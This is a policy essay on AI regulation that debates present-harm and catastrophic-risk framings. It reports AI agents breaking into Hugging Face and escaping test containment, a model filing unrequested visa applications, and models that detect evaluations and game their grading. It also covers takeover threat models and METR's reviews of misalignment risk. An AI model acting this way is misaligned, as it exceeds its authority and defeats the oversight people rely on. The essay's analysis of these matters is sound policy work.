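Colorado and New York regulate what firms use AI for, while other proposals would regulate the most powerful models regardless of their use. Congress has bills of both kinds. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* describes one bill that would have a federal agency write security standards for organisations that deploy AI agents, and another that would let the government order leading AI firms to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous.

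The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who favours regulating how models are used, compares a model to an electric motor. The same motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so he thinks it makes more sense to write rules for each of those than for motors. A bank knows that it is lending money, and financial regulators know what fair lending looks like, while the model's developer may know neither. Much of the documented harm also came from systems that are simple by today's standards, such as the health algorithm and the Dutch risk model. A law limited to the largest models would not have covered either.

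Deciding which models to regulate is also hard. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, which makes the size of that training a poorer guide to what a model can do.

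The first argument for regulating models is that a deployer, such as a shop or a bank, can test a chatbot on its own questions but can't retrain the model. A fault in the model also reaches every product built on it. Rules about use do little to stop criminals, who ignore them. Some harm also happens before there is any use to regulate. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that involved no customer. Even the EU's AI Act may not fully cover such a case, because it excludes testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

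Critics who focus on present harms disagree about whether to regulate only the uses of AI. In April 2023, Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and other researchers urged the EU to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its development as well as when it is applied. They warned that developers would otherwise use a standard disclaimer to pass responsibility to their customers. The exceptions in the European and Colorado laws suggest that this concern was justified.

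Rules for models have a serious practical weakness because regulators need a reliable way to test the models. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model could therefore pass the government's test with a dangerous ability undetected, then behave differently after release.

Legislators can give providers and deployers separate duties. The AI Act does this in its ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026. A provider may not sell a system intended for this purpose. It also may not sell a general image generator if such deepfakes are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such deepfakes. Dividing duties this way seems a better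 model for other harms than a general rule that places the burden on one side.

### The White House's demand for disclosure

On 9 October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the story. Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing, the first in May. Officials did not process any of the applications.

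The task force described disclosure as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the task force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, and Eastland describes the threatened consequences as unspecified. A White House task force's announcement cannot bind private companies unless it rests on a statute, or on an order or regulation that a statute authorizes.

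In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, as the legal basis for requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The current administration could rely on the same law, and the task force has started work with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). For now, its demand is closer to a warning than a law, but companies may well obey it because they want government contracts and fear worse rules.

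Laws that do require disclosure are narrower. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The unwanted visa applications would probably not count. The task force's phrase, "incidents involving their models", is too broad, since it could cover anything from a break-in to a wrong answer. A company that cannot tell what it must report will either send too much for anyone to read or interpret the rule in its own favour, as New York's employers could.

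Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA have generally avoided penalties from the aviation regulator. The regulator gives up some punishment to encourage reports, which help it learn about mistakes before they cause a crash. A similar rule for AI could spare a company fines for an incident it reported quickly while leaving victims free to sue.

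## Whether present harms are the right basis for policy

Premise 5 is that policy should rest on documented harms and bind those who can change their conduct. Few people object to the second claim, but the first is probably the most disputed step in the argument, because some researchers believe that nobody will be able to document the worst harms in time to prevent them.

### What documented harms offer a legislator

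A documented harm often comes with evidence about what would prevent it. Legislators who want developers to check what their tools predict can point to the health algorithm, which became much less biased when its manufacturer changed what it predicted. The victims are identifiable, so they can complain if a remedy fails. Researchers can also test the remedy. Evaluators estimated how much fraud fell after British banks had to repay victims, and auditors showed that New York was barely enforcing its hiring law.

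A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe is much harder to test. If governments slow AI development and no catastrophe follows, supporters will say the rule worked and opponents will say it was unnecessary. In a July 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, are "too unreliable to inform policy".

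A focus on present harms may also win more public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure. That may have changed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" policy conversations that month.

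### Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the companies

Critics also say that such warnings help the companies that issue them. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender repeated the charge to the BBC in May 2026, calling the warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She said they draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that the companies have a commercial motive, since a machine that could end humanity sounds worth an enormous investment.

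The blogger Scott Alexander rejects both explanations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

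The survey is good evidence that companies are not the only ones who believe in the danger. It is weaker evidence that the danger is real, because people who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. An executive can sincerely fear a product and still profit from saying so. A profit motive does not make a warning false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain.

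The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms depends on several causal steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, and this causes the distraction. The paper finds it simpler to explain the investment as a response to ChatGPT, with the faster development then making people worry. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily draw attention away from present harms.

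Events in September 2026 make the companies' interests look even more complicated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. According to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, David Sacks replied that they should "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Some critics suspect that the companies hope a voluntary slowdown will head off stricter rules. But dismissing catastrophic risk can also serve the industry, since Sacks opposed new rules by playing down the danger.

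### An experiment on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, in three online experiments between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

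Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms, how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be, depending on the experiment. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered it. In the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

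One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Researchers who test many hypotheses will find some differences by chance, and after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be chance. The earlier result was therefore probably due to chance too, though a small effect remains possible.

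These experiments cannot show what happens to legislators' attention. A survey respondent can worry about both bias and extinction, but a committee has to divide limited hearing time between them. On 30 September 2026, for instance, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI", at which METR's president testified (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

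Evidence about institutions is thin and mixed. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics from the 2026 edition to focus on risks from the most capable systems, explaining that other efforts, including a United Nations panel, would consider broader concerns. Critics can fairly cite this as an example of official attention moving away from present harms.

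But some of the biggest retreats from regulating present harms had causes other than warnings of catastrophe. European legislators delayed their rules on hiring and lending because technical standards were late, and the FTC lifted its ban on Rytr partly to avoid burdening innovation. To show that warnings of catastrophe displace other work, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and enforcement before and after the warnings became prominent, and allow for changes of government.

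### The claim that language models cannot reason

Some critics also ignore warnings of catastrophe because they don't think language models can reason. Hanna and Bender, who took this view in Scientific American, compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers to any question. If that were right, fears of a machine planning its own escape would be unfounded.

The results of 2026 have made this claim outdated. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Later in the year, models proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. These proofs are correct whether or not the models understand them. Models' abilities remain uneven, and in February they still struggled to count the objects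 in a picture or recover from basic mistakes in long tasks.

The claim that developers and deployers are responsible never depended on how capable a system is, so greater capability does not weaken it. Complaints about overselling also remain partly valid, since a model that proves theorems can still give bad advice about cables. Greater capability mainly undermines the quick dismissal of catastrophic risk, so a critic who wants policy to start with present harms now needs an argument that allows for very capable systems.

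Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI poses many real risks but calls the focus on extinction absurd. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that the laboratories are many innovations away from machines too capable for people to control. The gold medals AI systems have won do not refute this prediction about future research, but a year of rapid progress is a reason to hold it less confidently. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, offers sceptics a useful distinction between the direction in which AI is heading and the speed and scale of the change.

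### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the most developed argument about speed. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, rather than to a separate species. It offers "normal" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

Their prediction depends on three stages, which a review in Jotwell illustrates with legal work. A better language model is an *invention*. A research tool for lawyers built on the model is an *innovation*, and *diffusion* happens when law firms adopt it. The last stage is slow because firms have to reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. If AI's effects arrive at that pace, governments can respond to harms as they appear, which is roughly the approach in premise 5.

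Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the thesis without withdrawing it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also said they would write less about present-day harms, the subject of their earlier book *AI Snake Oil*, and more about the medium term.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more important clarification in May 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson had questioned whether AI's risks were normal (Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). In their reply, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute titled *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they explained that slow diffusion supports their view of jobs but not their view of misuse, because a criminal can use a new model without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. They rely instead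 on *resilience* against misuse, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For instance, hospitals and power companies could use AI to find their own weaknesses, and laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders better.

They prefer resilience to restrictions on what companies may release, partly because the most capable open models are only months behind closed ones. A ban on release would therefore gain little time. They admit that the US government has been bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

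The essay also says that such restrictions burden companies that are "not directly responsible" for what criminals do. This phrase conflicts with the responsibility claim if it means toolmakers never share the blame for misuse. The essay also leaves out accidents. Two months after it appeared, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and no criminal was involved.

Others reject the word "normal" altogether. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rightly objects that gradual effects would not prove that AI resembles earlier technologies, since a technology can spread slowly and still do something new. Some critics of the industry also dislike the label, including Audrey Watters, who writes about education and gave a talk against it in November (Watters, 2026, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*).

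### Losses that nobody could repair

Basing policy on documented harms works best when the first cases are small enough to learn from. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training models on human feedback, thinks people might not recover from the first loss of control over AI. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026.

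In lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that in a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he fears that because training rewards models for high scores, they may learn to game the grading rather than to help people, which is what their developers want.

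He puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He puts the chance at one in three that, without a slowdown, somebody could have a system powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). Both numbers are one expert's judgment, and nobody can check them against a record of past takeovers.

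Acting early can be justified with lower numbers. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and completely prevents either a hundred accidents a year that cost $20 million each, or a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $200 billion. Without the rule, the expected loss is $2 billion a year in both cases, so the rule is worth having in both. If legislators wait a year to deal with the accidents, the delay costs $2 billion but gives them a hundred cases to study. If they wait for evidence of the disaster, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that they will still have none after ten years, even though the rule would have been worth its cost each year.

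The philosopher Huw Price defends the general principle in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He responds to a call in a *Nature* editorial to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI poses risks today, and asks why people should not care about both.

The example also shows why critics distrust this reasoning. If the true annual chance of disaster were 0.001%, the expected loss would be $2 million a year, and the $1 billion rule would cost far more than it could be expected to save. Ten years without a disaster would be almost certain at that probability and very likely at 1%, so experience would hardly help anyone tell which probability was right. A legislator could justify nearly any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. Price's principle is a good reason to investigate unlikely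 disasters and take cheap precautions, but expensive precautions need some evidence that the disaster is plausible.

Liability does not solve the problem either, since even Weil's proposal for punitive damages needs a smaller accident to happen first.

### What a good safety record shows

Legislators could treat small harms as warnings if they reliably came before large ones. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that the absence of serious harm so far is weak evidence about what comes next. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by its researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026).

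They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training that made the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for the rating matters more than the rating itself, because a model that is safe because it is well trained will probably stay safe as it grows, but one that is merely too weak to do harm may not. Anthropic's own report lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The review was relatively light, because the three researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

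A second review, with much better access, examined whether AI could speed up AI research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months after that date. If legislators waited for public evidence that the threshold had been crossed and then took a year to pass a law, it would apply to models several generations newer.

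Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in deciding when to regulate AI. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. Both have already happened with present-day harms. New York wrote a hiring law that employers could easily avoid, and the Dutch authorities ran their risk model for years before anyone stopped them.

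Documented harm is sometimes a useful guide, however. The Hugging Face break-in was small compared with a takeover, but it involved agents escaping their developer's control, which is the kind of failure Christiano fears. Since July, a legislator who insists on documented harms has had a reason to regulate how companies contain their agents. The harm from the biased loan tool is no warning of that kind of failure. Premise 5 is therefore more useful against risks that produce small accidents first, and least useful against a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious damage.

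### Answerable for risks as well as harms

Some writers hold that developers are responsible for catastrophic risks for the same reasons they are responsible for present harms. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have such power to do harm, whether or not extinction is likely. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, urges readers of *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine, to be afraid and to support aggressive regulation. The 2023 reply to the pause letter treated fear of powerful machines as a way to hide the companies' choices, whereas these later writers count building such machines among those choices.

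Most of the premises also apply easily to catastrophic harms. People decide to train a more capable model, weaken its restraints for a test or release it. Premise 3 is in one respect easier to support here than for the health algorithm, whose makers could say they had not thought about the problem. A chief executive who has publicly warned of catastrophe can hardly call it unforeseeable. Even if such warnings are a sales pitch, as Bender suspects, a future plaintiff or prosecutor could use them as evidence.

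Premise 1 does not carry over, because the catastrophe has not happened. But people can be to blame for taking a risk even when nobody gets hurt. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong, and the police can charge them without waiting for a crash. Economists would call the danger to other road users an *externality*, because it falls on people who did not agree to it. An AI company that takes risks with strangers' safety is open to the same criticism, if the risks are real and the company could have reduced them.

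*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does today could make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust what they read might respond badly to a pandemic. This argument gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about present harms, though the paper describes possible mechanisms and does not estimate how likely they are.

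Many practical measures address both present harms and the risk of an AI takeover. Incident reports would reveal a biased screening tool as well as an agent that got out of its test environment. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay names transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as policies that people on both sides of its debate support. Legislators can adopt these without agreeing on how likely a takeover is.

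The same essay offers a way to judge the measures still in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts conduct before any harm has appeared, burdens people not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An act of Congress requiring developers to contain the hacking agents they test would hardly be extraordinary by that standard, because the harm has already occurred once and the rule would bind those who caused it. An emergency order blocking the release of a model that criminals might misuse would meet all three criteria, so it would need much stronger evidence.

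Christiano thinks the laboratories should go beyond containment and immediately stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Someone can agree that developers are responsible for every risk they take and still reject this demand, because whether it is justified depends on how likely a takeover is and whether rivals abroad would stop too.
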